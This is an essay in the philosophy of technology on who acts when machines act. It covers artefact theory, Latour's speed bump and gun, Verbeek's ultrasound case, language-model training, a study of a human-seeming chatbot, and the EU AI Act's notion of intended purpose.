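# Who acts when a machine acts: designers, users and AI systems in the philosophy of technology

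## Artefacts, intentions and the meanings of agency

A thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature. A householder sets one to 19 degrees and goes to bed. During the night the living room cools to 18, a strip of metal in the thermostat closes a circuit, and the boiler starts. Who turned the heating on? The manufacturer's engineers chose the rule that starts the boiler when the room is too cold, and the householder chose the temperature, but none of them closed the circuit that night.

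Philosophers of technology ask who acts when a machine acts. The answer matters little for a thermostat, but it may matter a good deal for cars that steer themselves and programs that write letters. Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. People readily say that a computer "decided" to refuse a loan, although one group of people designed the program and another chose to rely on it. Theories of distributed agency treat such an action as the work of several contributors, human or not, rather than of one. How far these theories help depends on what an artefact is and on which of several quite different things "distributed" means.

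### What the maker's intention fixes

An artefact is a thing that somebody made on purpose, such as a hammer, a coat, a thermostat or a computer program. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999), the philosopher Risto Hilpinen holds that an object is an artefact if and only if it has an author, and that it may have several. The object's existence and some of its properties must also depend on an author's intention to make an object of a certain kind. A tailor's intentional work on a coat also produces scraps, but only the coat is an artefact in the strict sense, because the tailor was not trying to make scraps.

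The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Artifact*, breaks the usual definition into three conditions (intentional production, some modification of material, a purpose) and shows that each is a matter of degree. People who walk from the kitchen to the vegetable garden every day wear a path into the grass without intending to make one. It is hard to say why an identical path, worn in the same way but on purpose, should be a different sort of thing. The entry also reports a finer classification by Randall Dipert. His book *Artifacts, art works, and agency* (Dipert 1993) starts from an account of agents and intentions and builds up to an account of making. In his classification, a stone that someone picks up and hammers with is an instrument, and a stone that someone has shaped for hammering is a tool. An artefact proper, such as a claw hammer, is a tool that its maker also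 intends other people to recognise as one, so the maker has the user in mind from the start.

In *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, Juvshik (2021) defends a strict form of the common view, on which a thing is an artefact of kind K only if it is the successful product of an intention to make a K. An intention somewhere in the thing's causal history is not enough. A carpenter's great-grandparents intended to have a child, and the chair would not exist without that child, but the carpenter made the chair because the carpenter intended to make one. Juvshik argues that all the apparent counterexamples he considers, including things that people make by accident and things that machines or computer programs produce, also involve an intention to make that kind of thing, though not where one would first look for it.

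The maker's intention determines less about an artefact's behaviour than it may seem to. Hilpinen distinguishes an artefact's intended character from its actual character, which is always much richer. The engineers intended a switch that responds to temperature, but they did not intend it to click or to keep a spider warm behind the cover. For an artefact to be successful, Hilpinen requires only that it satisfy some description, in the maker's intention, of what kind of thing it is. He also allows anyone to judge it by a purpose that its maker never considered.

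Other philosophers give the maker a smaller role. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the idea that function depends on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed". Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that on some accounts the practices and goals of users fix the function. Vermaas, in *Produced to Use*, explores characterising artefacts by use plans, the series of actions by which a user should reach a goal with them.

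A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, easily passes Hilpinen's test, because a company set out to make a program that answers questions in prose and succeeded. But the gap between intended and actual character is much wider in a language model than in a thermostat.

### Designers, users and operators

The designer decides what an artefact is like and what it is for, and the end user uses the finished product. Suppose a housing association orders five hundred thermostats that cut out at 20 degrees, whatever temperature the tenant sets. Besides the designer and the end user, there is now a commissioning user, a person or body that orders an artefact for a goal of its own (here, a smaller gas bill). Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who call this party the "user", use the term "triadic agency" for what the commissioning user, designer and artefact bring about together.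 AI adds an operator, the person who sets up and runs an AI agent from models and software that other people made. These roles can overlap in one person, and hundreds of people can share a role.

Agency also has a weaker and a stronger sense. Anything that makes a difference to what happens has causal agency, whether or not it has a mind. The thermostat has causal agency because the boiler would have stayed cold if the thermostat's contact had not closed. Intentional agency, the stronger sense, is acting on an intention. The householder had a general intention to keep the room at 19 degrees every night, but nobody intended the boiler to start at four.

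Responsibility is a separate question from agency. A toddler who turns the heating dial acts, and has an intention of sorts, but is not responsible for the gas bill. A landlord who never had the boiler serviced can be blamed for failing to act. An argument that moves from who acted to who is responsible therefore needs an extra premise about what the person knew, could control or had a duty to do.

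### How an AI system comes to behave as it does

A thermostat's designer can write down the whole rule it follows: if the room is colder than the set temperature, close the contact. No one writes such a rule for a large language model. Its behaviour develops in stages, and different people make the decisions at each stage.

The model is first trained on text. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). If the word that actually comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The software then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that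 would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Engineers at the developer choose the texts, the size of the model and the learning procedure, but nobody chooses which patterns end up in the weights. The people who wrote the texts supplied most of the content, usually without knowing it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) stresses that such models come from generic learning algorithms and large amounts of data, with no rules programmed in beforehand.

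At this point a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer trains it further with rewards. The model produces several answers to a request. Human raters, a second model or an automatic check, such as whether code runs, scores each answer, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The developer's staff decide what should get a high score, and the raters decide how that applies to each answer. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. An answer that raters like for a bad reason gets the same reward as one they like for a good reason.

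A company that builds a product on the model, which may not be the company that trained it, then writes standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation. These might tell the model to answer questions about train times and not to discuss politics. The end user adds a request. Teams of programmers do something similar for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) discuss the configuration files in which such a team can specify how the agent should work, including ethical constraints. All of these texts make some outputs more likely and others less likely, but they do not determine the output in the way that a line of ordinary program code does.

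The last stage is software that lets the system act. A language model by itself produces only text. A surrounding program reads the text, carries out any command it finds there (search the web, change this file, send this email), feeds the result back to the model as more text, and repeats the process. Engineers call the combination an AI agent. The developers of the surrounding program decide which commands exist. The operator decides what the task is, which accounts and files the agent can reach, and how long it runs before a person checks on it. The software usually draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, so the same request can lead to different results. Somebody chose how much randomness to allow, but nobody chooses the result of each draw.

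Ferrario counts the need for retraining as part of what an AI system is, so a developer may return to a finished stage and change the weights of a product that people already use.

A choice can be made without any of these people intending it. Cheong and colleagues describe a coding agent that, in adding a feature to a program, also settles how long the program will keep user data and whether personal details go into the logs. The agent submits the change and a developer approves it, but it may be that nobody made those choices deliberately. This fits Chai and Railton's more general account, in which people still mostly supply the end goal, as a passenger names a destination to a driverless taxi, and the system has latitude over the intermediate goals and the plan. But an intermediate goal can matter more than the end goal. The person who asked for the feature may have cared very little about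 it and a good deal about privacy.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilpinen treats authorship as a matter of degree. He borrows a scale from the thirteenth-century philosopher Bonaventure, who distinguished the scribe who copies a book, the compiler who combines other people's texts, the commentator who adds his own explanations, and the author proper. A company that adds two pages of instructions to a model from elsewhere falls somewhere in the middle of that scale, which suggests that the resulting system has an author to some degree.

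### Unforeseen, in three senses

Outputs that the designers did not predict come in three kinds, and the difference matters a great deal when something goes wrong.

Sometimes people fail to foresee a harm because they didn't check for it. For example, a pharmacy might put a chatbot on its website without testing any questions about doses for children, and the bot might give a dangerous answer in its first week. An afternoon of testing would have found the problem. The pharmacy could truthfully say that it did not foresee the answer, but that would be closer to admitting fault than to offering an excuse.

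Sometimes people can foresee a kind of output but not the particular instance. Anyone who deploys a language model can expect it to invent a reference now and then, though nobody can predict which reader will get which non-existent article. Insurers and engineers routinely face this sort of uncertainty and prepare for the kind of error, with measures such as a warning, a check against a library catalogue or a compensation fund.

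Sometimes nobody could have predicted even the kind of thing a system would do without running it. Chai and Railton give the benign example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its makers aimed for strong play, so its strength was no surprise. But it also played entirely new moves and series of moves, which nobody could have found by studying the code beforehand, only by letting the program train and watching it play.

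A case can move from one of these categories to another. Once someone has run a system and published what it did, everyone who comes later can foresee that kind of behaviour. And if a designer skipped a cheap and safe trial run, the case becomes one where nobody looked, even if only a run could have shown the problem. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm, because nobody could foresee or control what the machine did. The case for such a gap is strongest when only a run could reveal the behaviour. Even then, the gap may be narrower than it looks, because releasing a system that one knows to be unpredictable is a deliberate act.

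### Four things that "distributed agency" can mean

Someone who calls the agency behind an outcome distributed may be making any of four claims:

1. Many causes contributed to the outcome.
2. Several parties acted jointly.
3. The whole formed one agent.
4. Agency lies in the relations between people and things, and has no single owner.

The claim that an outcome had many causes is almost never false. The engineers, the householder, the gas company and the cold night all contributed to the warm living room, but by the same standard the carpenter's great-grandparents contributed to the chair. The claim is also compatible with even the old-fashioned view that one person acted and everything else was equipment.

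Joint action also requires each party to intend that they act together and to adjust to the other, as two people do when they carry a table downstairs. A company that trains a model and a stranger who runs an agent on it a year later share no such intention, and may never hear of each other. A thermostat cannot share a plan with anyone. Whoever counts an artefact as a party to joint action must therefore either credit it with intentions or explain joint action without them.

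Calling the whole one agent compares it to a company or a state, which can hold to a policy while its members come and go. Chai and Railton accept that an organised group may consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself. To defend the claim, one would need to show that the combination of people and machines has goals of its own and guides its actions by them. A householder with a thermostat has no goal beyond the householder's, but a firm with a thousand staff and a hundred AI agents plausibly has goals of its own. In the firm's case, the difficult question is how blame for its act should pass down to anyone inside it.

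The relational claim is the most radical of the four. Its best-known sources are Bruno Latour, the French sociologist, and Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology. On this view, when a navigator settles on a course with a chart and a radar screen, the decision takes shape through the interaction between navigator and instruments, and it is artificial to say which part the navigator supplied. Nor would a defender of this view say what share of the heating belonged to the householder, because there were never separate shares. The view therefore offers little support to anyone who hopes to divide agency fairly between designers and users.

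It is easy to move from one item on this list to the next without noticing. A long inventory of contributors to an accident proves that the accident had many causes, but on its own it doesn't prove anything about joint action, composite agents or relations.

### Whether to use the word at all

Some philosophers would rather not speak of the agency of things, while others think the term is useful if defined by what a system can do.

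Chai and Railton take the latter approach. They list seven capacities: to represent the surroundings and one's own options, to have goals, to attach expected values to the options, to select and start a behaviour, to plan and monitor a sequence of actions, to learn when results differ from expectations, and to do all this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so a system has a profile rather than a yes-or-no status. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, and a thermostat presumably has no more. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts up when dust gathers has a low but real profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent to some extent, as long as its limits are kept in mind. They contrast it with a speck of dust in a draught, which might follow the same path across the floor from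 quite different causes.

Louis Longin also argues for a gradual concept of agency. In his view, both the traditional notion, which requires intentional mental states, and the very inclusive ones fail to distinguish systems by what they can do. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had earlier proposed criteria for agency that a program can meet without a mind. These approaches are attractive because they replace a dispute about a word with something one can examine. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) look for a path between inflated and deflated accounts of language models. They hold that one must explain the architecture of such models in detail before settling whether they are agents.

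One argument for separate terms is that "agent" already has two meanings. Engineers use it for software that carries out tasks. Cheong and colleagues note that philosophers use "agency" in discussions of intention and of action that flows from mental states. They also quote Mussgnug, a philosopher who explicitly uses the engineers' word as a technical term that implies no moral or epistemic agency. Ordinary readers, who get no such warning, read that "the agent deleted the files" and picture somebody who could have chosen not to. Lucy Suchman, who has studied how people deal with machines since the 1980s, wants social scientists to challenge talk that mystifies AI's agency, and Schrape (2025) quotes her with approval in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*. Such talk also has a commercial use, because a firm that speaks of what its agent decided can shift the blame onto the agent.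 If people kept "agency" for persons and spoke of the behaviour or effects of machines, anyone who inferred that a machine was responsible would at least have to do so openly.

One objection is that a single word for everything a machine does would group the vacuum cleaner with the hammer, despite a real difference between them. Defenders of separate terms can reply that we can describe this difference by saying that one device plans and the other does not, without using a word that suggests guilt. That reply seems right, though limited, and the dispute on this point is partly about which words are appropriate.

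The capacity approach has a more serious weakness, which different wording would not fix. A profile describes what a system can do, but does not show what happened on a particular occasion. A human supervisor of an automated system can judge carefully, but can also get bored and trust the screen. Only the details of the case can show whether the supervisor was judging carefully or trusting the screen when they pressed "approve".

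## The speed bump and the ultrasound scanner: effects designed and effects nobody designed

A speed bump has none of the seven capacities that Chai and Railton look for in an agent. It has no goals, cannot learn, and does not represent the road or the cars. Yet drivers brake for it even when the street is empty. This is about the simplest case, because the speed bump's main effect is the one its designers intended. An ultrasound scanner in a maternity clinic is a harder case, because it changed what it means to expect a child without anyone intending that.

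### A policeman made of concrete

The best-known account of the speed bump comes from Bruno Latour, who helped to found actor-network theory. This approach describes people and things in the same terms, and explains what each can do by its connections with the others. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour describes a university that wants cars to go slowly on its campus. Its engineers build a concrete speed bump instead of relying on signs and warnings. Drivers who obey a sign ideally slow down to avoid hitting a student, while drivers who meet the bump slow down to protect their car's suspension. Latour remarks that in his experience, at least in France, many more people respond to the second, selfish reason. The university's chancellor is satisfied as long as the cars she sees from her window are going slowly.

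Latour calls what the engineers did delegation. Philip Brey, a Dutch philosopher of technology, defines this in *Artifacts as Social Agents* (2005) as passing an action to another party, human or not, that performs it more effectively or efficiently. Latour suggests in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) that we imagine what people would have to do without a thing to see how much they have delegated to it. Without the bump, a police officer would have to stand on that stretch of road day and night. The French call a speed bump a *gendarme couché*, a policeman lying down.

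Latour places the speed bump at the end of a series of substitutes. A worker can wave a red flag at traffic. A mechanical figure in a yellow suit can do the same, and Latour once slowed down for one on a motorway before he saw that it was a machine. A sign can replace the figure, and a bump can replace the sign. Latour considers moving back and forth along this series a large part of a road engineer's job.

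Delegation also separates an act from the people who performed it. The engineers may have retired, but their decision still slows the cars. A full account of who slowed a car therefore has to include people who are nowhere near the road, but it doesn't have to attribute intentions to the speed bump.

When a speed bump replaces a police officer, ambulance drivers have to brake like everybody else, although an officer would have waved them through. Latour describes a similar problem with doors. A strong spring closes a door automatically, but it slams the door in the face of any visitor who doesn't know about it. A hydraulic closer shuts the door gently, but it takes its energy from the push of whoever comes in, so Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get through unaided. The manufacturer presumably didn't intend to keep them out, but even a device that does just what its designers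 wanted will usually have other effects as well.

### Scripts, and people who refuse them

The makers of the hydraulic door closer had to guess what its users would be like, and guessed that they would be strong enough to push the door. Madeleine Akrich, a colleague of Latour's in Paris, used the word "script" for the behaviour that an artefact's design calls for from its users. A hotel that attaches a heavy weight to each room key is asking guests to leave the key at the desk. In Brey's account, a script includes the setting as well as the user's part. A traffic light directs traffic only where drivers watch it from the road and have learned to stop at red.

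Latour's example of a refused script is his own car, which flashed a red light and sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt. One morning, in a bad mood, he decided to break the law and drive without it, but gave in after twenty seconds of the alarm. He was irritated enough to have his mechanics disconnect the switch from the sensor, and then drove unbelted. The manufacturers' engineers later designed a belt that wraps itself around the driver when the door closes, which the driver can avoid only by driving with the door open.

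In Latour's terms, the engineers had a programme of action ("if the car is moving, the driver wears a belt") and he had an antiprogramme. He asks where the morality lies when he does buckle up, and answers that he, the car, the engineers and the police together make him behave. This fairly describes the morning he gave in, but it fits a drive after the visit to the garage less well. By then the engineers' design has failed and no police officer is watching, so it is natural to say that Latour and his mechanics brought about the unbelted drive.

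The same artefact can therefore leave designers with a large share in what happens or with hardly any. Much depends on how hard it was for the user to do otherwise. A driver can ignore a flashing light, but an interlock that keeps the engine from starting leaves a driver without tools or a helpful mechanic very little choice. Brey notes that the United States briefly required such an interlock in every new car.

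### The gun and the person holding it

Latour's most famous example is the gun. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, replies that people kill people. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour calls the campaigners' view materialist because it holds that a gun makes an ordinary citizen who picks it up dangerous. On the lobby's view, the gun is a neutral tool. A good person will use it well, and a murderer would have killed without one, only less efficiently. Latour admits that he is caricaturing both sides.

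Latour's own account starts with someone who is angry and wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it, and so gets a gun. If the person carries out the original plan, the lobby's description fits. If the gun's purpose replaces the person's own, the campaigners are right. But Latour thinks that more often a new goal appears that belonged to neither at the start, as when someone who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. He calls this shift translation, and says that the actor is now a third party, a citizen-gun. The gun changes too, since in an angry person's hand it is no longer the same thing as it was in a drawer. Latour concludes that the "actants" (his word for anything that acts, human or not) must share responsibility for the action.

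This claim is much stronger than the claim that a killing has many causes, because it turns the person and the gun into a single agent, and it needs more support than Latour gives it. He offers no evidence on how often a gun in the hand changes what people want, a question that needs research rather than a vignette. Even when this happens, the new wish to kill is the person's. The gun helped cause it, but a gun doesn't want anything, so it is hard to see what goal the citizen-gun has beyond the citizen's. A share in an action also doesn't automatically bring a share of the responsibility for it. Latour may only mean that a full explanation has to mention the gun. If so, he is right, and the gun lobby is wrong to leave it out, but the killer is no less guilty.

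In a later book, *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour gave a test for what counts as an actor. A thing passes if it makes a difference to what some other agent does and some trial would let us detect that difference. The speed bump passes easily, since we could remove it for a week and measure how fast people drive. The test is attractive because it replaces a dispute over essences with something close to an experiment. But it detects only causal agency, since a thing can pass without intending anything.

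### From expecting to choosing

Somebody wanted the speed bump to have its effect, but nobody planned the effect that Peter-Paul Verbeek discusses in his main example, obstetric ultrasound. Verbeek belongs to postphenomenology, a school founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde, which studies how technologies shape people's experience of the world. In Verbeek's version, mediation theory, a technology in use helps determine how the world appears to its users and who they are in relation to that world. He applies this theory to ultrasound in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a collection he edited with Peter Kroes in 2014.

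On his account, the scanner turns echoes into a picture from which a doctor can take measurements. One of these is the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, because a thick fold raises the estimated chance of Down's syndrome and some other conditions. Each measurement has a normal range that the fetus can fall inside or outside, so the doctor can talk about the fetus as a patient. Where abortion is available, a congenital disease becomes a form of suffering that the parents could prevent. Earlier generations would have called the child's condition fate, but these parents have to decide whether to let the pregnancy continue.

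Declining the scan is also a decision, so it does not restore the old situation. Verbeek mentions "wrongful life" cases, in which children have sued their parents or doctors over having been born. He also insists that the scanner does not determine what parents do. Nobody has to end a pregnancy because of a scan, but the parents face a question they would not otherwise have faced, and other people can hold them responsible for the answer.

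Verbeek notes that the developers of ultrasound did not have medical diagnosis specifically in mind, let alone a change in abortion practices. But doctors measure the neck fold to estimate the chance of Down's syndrome, and whoever introduced that measurement can hardly have been surprised when some parents acted on it. Nobody aimed at the wider change, in which every pregnancy came to involve a decision, even for parents who want no tests. Unintended effects can still be predictable, though. A thoughtful observer who knew about the scans and the law on abortion could probably have foreseen this one, and people seem to have missed it because they weren't looking for it.

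Verbeek uses the term "composite intentionality" to explain what the machine contributes. Philosophers use "intentionality" in two senses. In the tradition of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, it means directedness, as thinking and seeing are always directed at something. In the more familiar sense, it means having intentions. Verbeek connects the two, because what people intend depends on how things appear to them. He also holds that some instruments have a directedness of their own, and he calls intentionality composite when that directedness combines with a person's. An ultrasound probe, for example, sends out sound too high for anyone to hear and registers the echoes, while the parents look at the screen. What they see there, a fetus with a measurable neck, depends on both the probe's directedness to echoes and the parents' directedness to the picture. Ordinary spectacles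 have no such directedness to combine with the wearer's, because the wearer just looks through them at things that other people can see unaided.

In other cases, Verbeek thinks, person and device merge. His example, from a Dutch medical journal, is a man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors had implanted an electrode in his brain. The stimulation greatly reduced his symptoms, but he also lost his inhibitions, had affairs and spent too much money, and he did not notice the change until the doctors switched the device off. With it off, he was bedridden. In the end he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have the stimulation and be protected from himself. Verbeek describes the man's intentions under stimulation as the product of a hybrid, half human and half technology. But the man chose the hospital while the device was off, and anyone who thinks that was the right time to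 ask him still distinguishes what the man himself wants from what he wants with the electrode running.

The ultrasound case is also an example of what Ihde calls the designer fallacy. He modelled the name on the "intentional fallacy" in literary criticism, the mistake of thinking that a poem means whatever its author meant by it. The designer fallacy is the belief that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it, so that one could work out its place in people's lives from what the designers intended. Ihde holds instead that technologies are multistable: the same device can settle into different uses and meanings in different settings. The makers' intentions may make a device an ultrasound scanner without determining how scanning changes pregnancy.

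Verbeek accepts that a technology's effects are hard to predict from its design, but he rejects this as an excuse for designers. Industrial designers have methods for making an educated guess about how people will use a product, and he thinks that once they know that technologies shape moral decisions, they have a duty to make that guess.

### Is a pothole an agent?

If making a difference to what drivers do is enough for agency, then potholes, black ice and a low sun are agents too. Deborah Johnson, in earlier work with Thomas Powers, argued that a speed bump is an agent and a pothole isn't, because designers gave the bump a function and a directedness to cars. Brey replies, in his chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, that this directedness comes entirely from people. Designers and traffic controllers, not the bump, intended cars to slow down, and they used the bump to bring this about.

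Brey mainly worries about what we lose if we call such things agents. We explain what a person did by the person's reasons, and what a rock did by causes. We can argue with people, plead with them or threaten them, but we can change what a speed bump does only by rebuilding it or digging it up. We also hold people to account. If "agent" covers screwdrivers as well, we can no longer use the word to mark these differences. In his 2005 paper, Brey made a similar complaint about actor-network theory's single vocabulary for people and things. People resist physical force by disabling the device, as Latour did with his seat belt, but they resist symbols by producing other symbols. A vocabulary that treats concrete and road signs alike cannot express that difference or single out human beings as oppressed or morally responsible.

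Brey suggests the term "moral factor" instead, for anything that helps to bring about a morally important outcome or influences moral behaviour. A speed bump is an intentional factor in safe driving, and a pothole is an accidental one. Both make driving safer, while oil on the road makes it more dangerous, whether somebody poured it there on purpose or it leaked from a lorry. Only human beings are responsible, both for themselves and for the factors they put in place.

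Verbeek replies that moral agency arises from the relations between people and things, and that neither has it by itself. He says critics keep refuting a claim that hardly anyone makes, that things are agents by themselves. He rejects the radical separation of people from things but keeps the distinction between them. Brey is willing to say that a person and an artefact together have agency, but he denies that the artefact therefore has some of it. He compares this inference to arguing that salt must have the properties of a liquid because salty water is liquid. He also points out that people without any artefacts can still deliberate and act.

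Brey has the stronger argument about the word "agent". We can describe the speed bump and the scanner without it, and people do deliberate without equipment. But his own terms fit the ultrasound scanner less well. He calls a factor positive if it supports a moral principle and negative if it undermines one. Whether the scanner supports or undermines a principle depends on one's views about abortion and disability, which are what the parents now have to make up their minds about. The scanner's most important effect was that parents had to face these questions, and Verbeek's account describes that effect better than Brey's.

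### Where the values are

In the same collection, the American philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a stricter position, the value neutrality thesis that artefacts do not have or contain values. For Pitt, a value is a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Guns don't endorse anything, so by this definition they have no values. Pitt grants that human beings rarely kill with their bare hands and that people with guns do the killing, but he still attributes the killing to the people and not to the guns.

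Pitt tests the thesis on a famous story from the political theorist Langdon Winner. According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses had the bridges over a Long Island parkway built too low for buses to pass under, which kept poor and black residents of the city away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, as Pitt notes, but he asks where in the drawings we would find the value if the story were true. We could point to the number for the bridge's height, but the drawings would contain many such numbers, including one for the depth of the roadbed, and none of them is recognisable as a prejudice. He adds that so many people, each with their own values, make so many decisions on the way to any artefact that it makes no sense to pick out one value as the artefact's.

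The demand to point to the value in an object would also rule out purposes, since nobody can point to a thermostat's purpose in its wiring diagram, yet it has one. Pitt is surely right that Moses's motives, whatever they were, belonged to Moses, but it doesn't follow that the bridges were neutral. As Brey puts it, ten-foot buses do not fit under nine-foot bridges, however anyone interprets them. In a city where poorer residents depended on buses, bridges of that height would shut those residents out, even after Moses had died or changed his mind. The same bridges would shut nobody out if everyone had a car.

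In another chapter of the collection, Ibo van de Poel and Kroes distinguish the value designers intend, the value an artefact embodies and the value people realise in using it. Pitt's argument works against anyone who confuses the first two, but it has little bearing on ultrasound, because Verbeek never claims that the scanner contains a value. Parents had views about disability and abortion before scans existed, and the scan gave them an occasion to apply those views to a particular child.

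### Changing what people can do

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers want to give artefacts a role in morality without calling them agents. Their idea, as the editors summarise it in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, is the action scheme, the set of actions open to a person or group in a given situation. A new artefact changes this set by adding some options and making others more or less attractive. Users remain responsible for choosing among the options, while designers have a second-order responsibility for having changed them.

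This scheme works well for most of the cases so far. A speed bump makes driving fast less attractive, and a gun makes killing possible for someone too weak to do it by hand. A scanner adds the option of a test and, depending on the result, of an abortion. It also removes the option of having a child without making a decision about testing. The scheme accounts less easily for how a scan changes the way parents see the fetus. They weigh their options differently after seeing a picture and a measurement, even where the options are the same.

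Illies and Meijers also object that if a man and his pistol together form a moral agent, as Verbeek holds, then both deserve the blame, and we should have to send the pistol to prison along with the murderer. Verbeek finds this a strange inference. People and things can play different parts in an action, and a pistol can shape what somebody did without being something we could blame. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but if all the blame goes to people, it isn't clear what calling the agency "composite" adds to what Illies and Meijers already say, which is that people act under conditions that other people have altered.

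Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn think even Illies and Meijers concede too much. *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (2011) discusses both Verbeek's view and this more moderate one, and concludes that artefacts are neutral tools with instrumental value at most. A change in people's options might not persuade them because a landslide that blocks a road also changes what people can do, and we don't give landslides a role in morality for that reason. In a later comment on Verbeek, Peterson similarly argues that a mountain affects what climbers do and decide, but that it would be absurd to credit it with intentions. Artefacts differ from mountains only in having an intentional history, because somebody designed them with something in mind.

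Verbeek answers with the ultrasound scanner, whose effect on pregnancy nobody intended. But if a thing can matter morally without any intention behind its effect, then so can the mountain, which also affects people without anyone intending it. Verbeek needs some other difference between mountains and scanners, and he says that technologies have an intentional future as well as an intentional past. People can redesign a scanner, change which measurements appear in the report or stop offering the scan routinely, whereas nobody is in charge of the mountain. This difference is real and important, but it is a difference in what people can do about the two things. It fits best with the second-order responsibility that Illies and Meijers describe, provided that this extends beyond the manufacturer to the clinics that offer scans and the health authorities that set the rules for them. Such a responsibility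 would also continue after the design was finished, so someone who did not foresee an effect in the first year could still be at fault for ignoring it in the tenth.

### When the artefact answers back

A speed bump gives every driver the same reason to slow down. A scanner displays a picture and some numbers, and people interpret them. A chatbot composes an interpretation for its user, and composes another when the user objects. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) build on Ihde, Verbeek and actor-network theory, and regard this as a new kind of mediation. They write that conversational systems "actively propose agency distributions", which users then accept, reject or renegotiate. For example, a chatbot that offers to draft a difficult letter is proposing a division of labour that the user may not have thought of.

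Their evidence comes largely from two studies in which people chatted for a month with Day, a chatbot the researchers had built to seem human. In one, the researchers then interviewed the participants in three stages. Participants reread their own conversations, looked at excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's internal workings, including the profile it had compiled of them and the goals the researchers had programmed for its conversations. Eleven of the 22 participants described Day as having its own agenda. After seeing the programmed goals, all of them reconsidered what had happened but kept saying that Day "wanted" things.

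The participants who suspected an agenda were partly right, since the researchers had one. To that extent Day resembles a speed bump whose engineers have stayed hidden, and talk about what the chatbot wanted indirectly described what its designers wanted. But the comparison holds only for Day's general goals, because nobody at the university wrote or approved the particular sentences it used to pursue them.

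The other study comes closer to the ultrasound case. The researchers had a language model infer each participant's values from their conversations with Day, then showed them the result next to their own answers to a standard questionnaire. The model's ratings were within one point of the participant's own in about 64 per cent of cases. Five of the 20 participants preferred the model's profile to their own. One of them realised that she had misread some of the survey questions, and another attributed her cautious answers to a Korean habit of always choosing a middle option. Some participants found the model's written reasons so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves.

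As with the scan, a machine presents something in measurable form, and people then see it differently. But a doctor can check an estimate from a scan against a further test or the child at birth. The main check on a portrait of someone's values is that person's own judgement, which the portrait had just altered. The machine may have corrected the participant who discovered her misreading, or merely persuaded her, and it is hard to say how she or anyone else could tell. With 20 participants and one chatbot, the study can show that such a portrait can alter someone's judgement, but not how often this happens. Three quarters of the participants did not prefer the machine's version.

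Conversational systems also challenge one of the ways Brey distinguishes people from things. He says that we can deliberate with people, but can only deal physically with things that lack the capacity for moral deliberation. Users argue with chatbots, and the output often changes as a result. Yet no one can punish a chatbot or expect it to answer for its advice. Being able to reason with something and being able to hold it responsible used to go together as marks of a person, but chatbots have only the first.

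Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, shows that there is no need to call such a system an agent. He uses the notion of an affordance, a relation between a thing and its users that makes some action or response natural. A chair affords sitting, for example, because its shape suits the human body. Affordances can matter morally even when the artefact has no intentions. According to Klenk, generative AI affords "experience-as-real", which means that it makes it natural for people to experience its output as if it came from somebody who meant it, even if they do not believe that the system is conscious. That would explain why Day's users kept talking about what the system wanted after they had seen the program.

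Designers have considerable control over how strong this invitation is. Klenk mentions that conversational interfaces, apparent memory and voices reinforce it. Whoever chooses these features alters the user's situation in the same sense as an engineer who lays a speed bump, and bears the same second-order responsibility, even if nobody could have predicted the particular advice a user got.

Refusing the script is harder for a chatbot's user than it was for Latour. His seat-belt alarm was loud and annoying, he knew what it was for, and a mechanic could disconnect it. A chatbot's suggestion about what a user really values can feel like the user's own insight. Several participants in the study by Yun and colleagues noticed at the time that they were deferring to the machine's reasoning.

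## The EU's rule on intended purpose: who decides what a language model is for

The researchers who built Day had a purpose for it, even if its users had to guess what that was. A company that sells a general chatbot often cannot say what its customers will use it for. This matters in the European Union, because a company's duties under the AI Act (2024) depend largely on what its system is for. If an employer asks a general chatbot to rank four hundred applications for a job, the chatbot is working as a recruitment tool, although its maker may never have intended to build one.

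### What counts as a purpose in the Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must assess for safety. Others have a purpose listed in the Act, including recruitment, education, policing and border control.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider has to manage the system's risks, document it in detail, declare that it conforms to the rules and register it. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties, such as telling people that it is using AI to make decisions about them and assigning competent staff to oversee the system.

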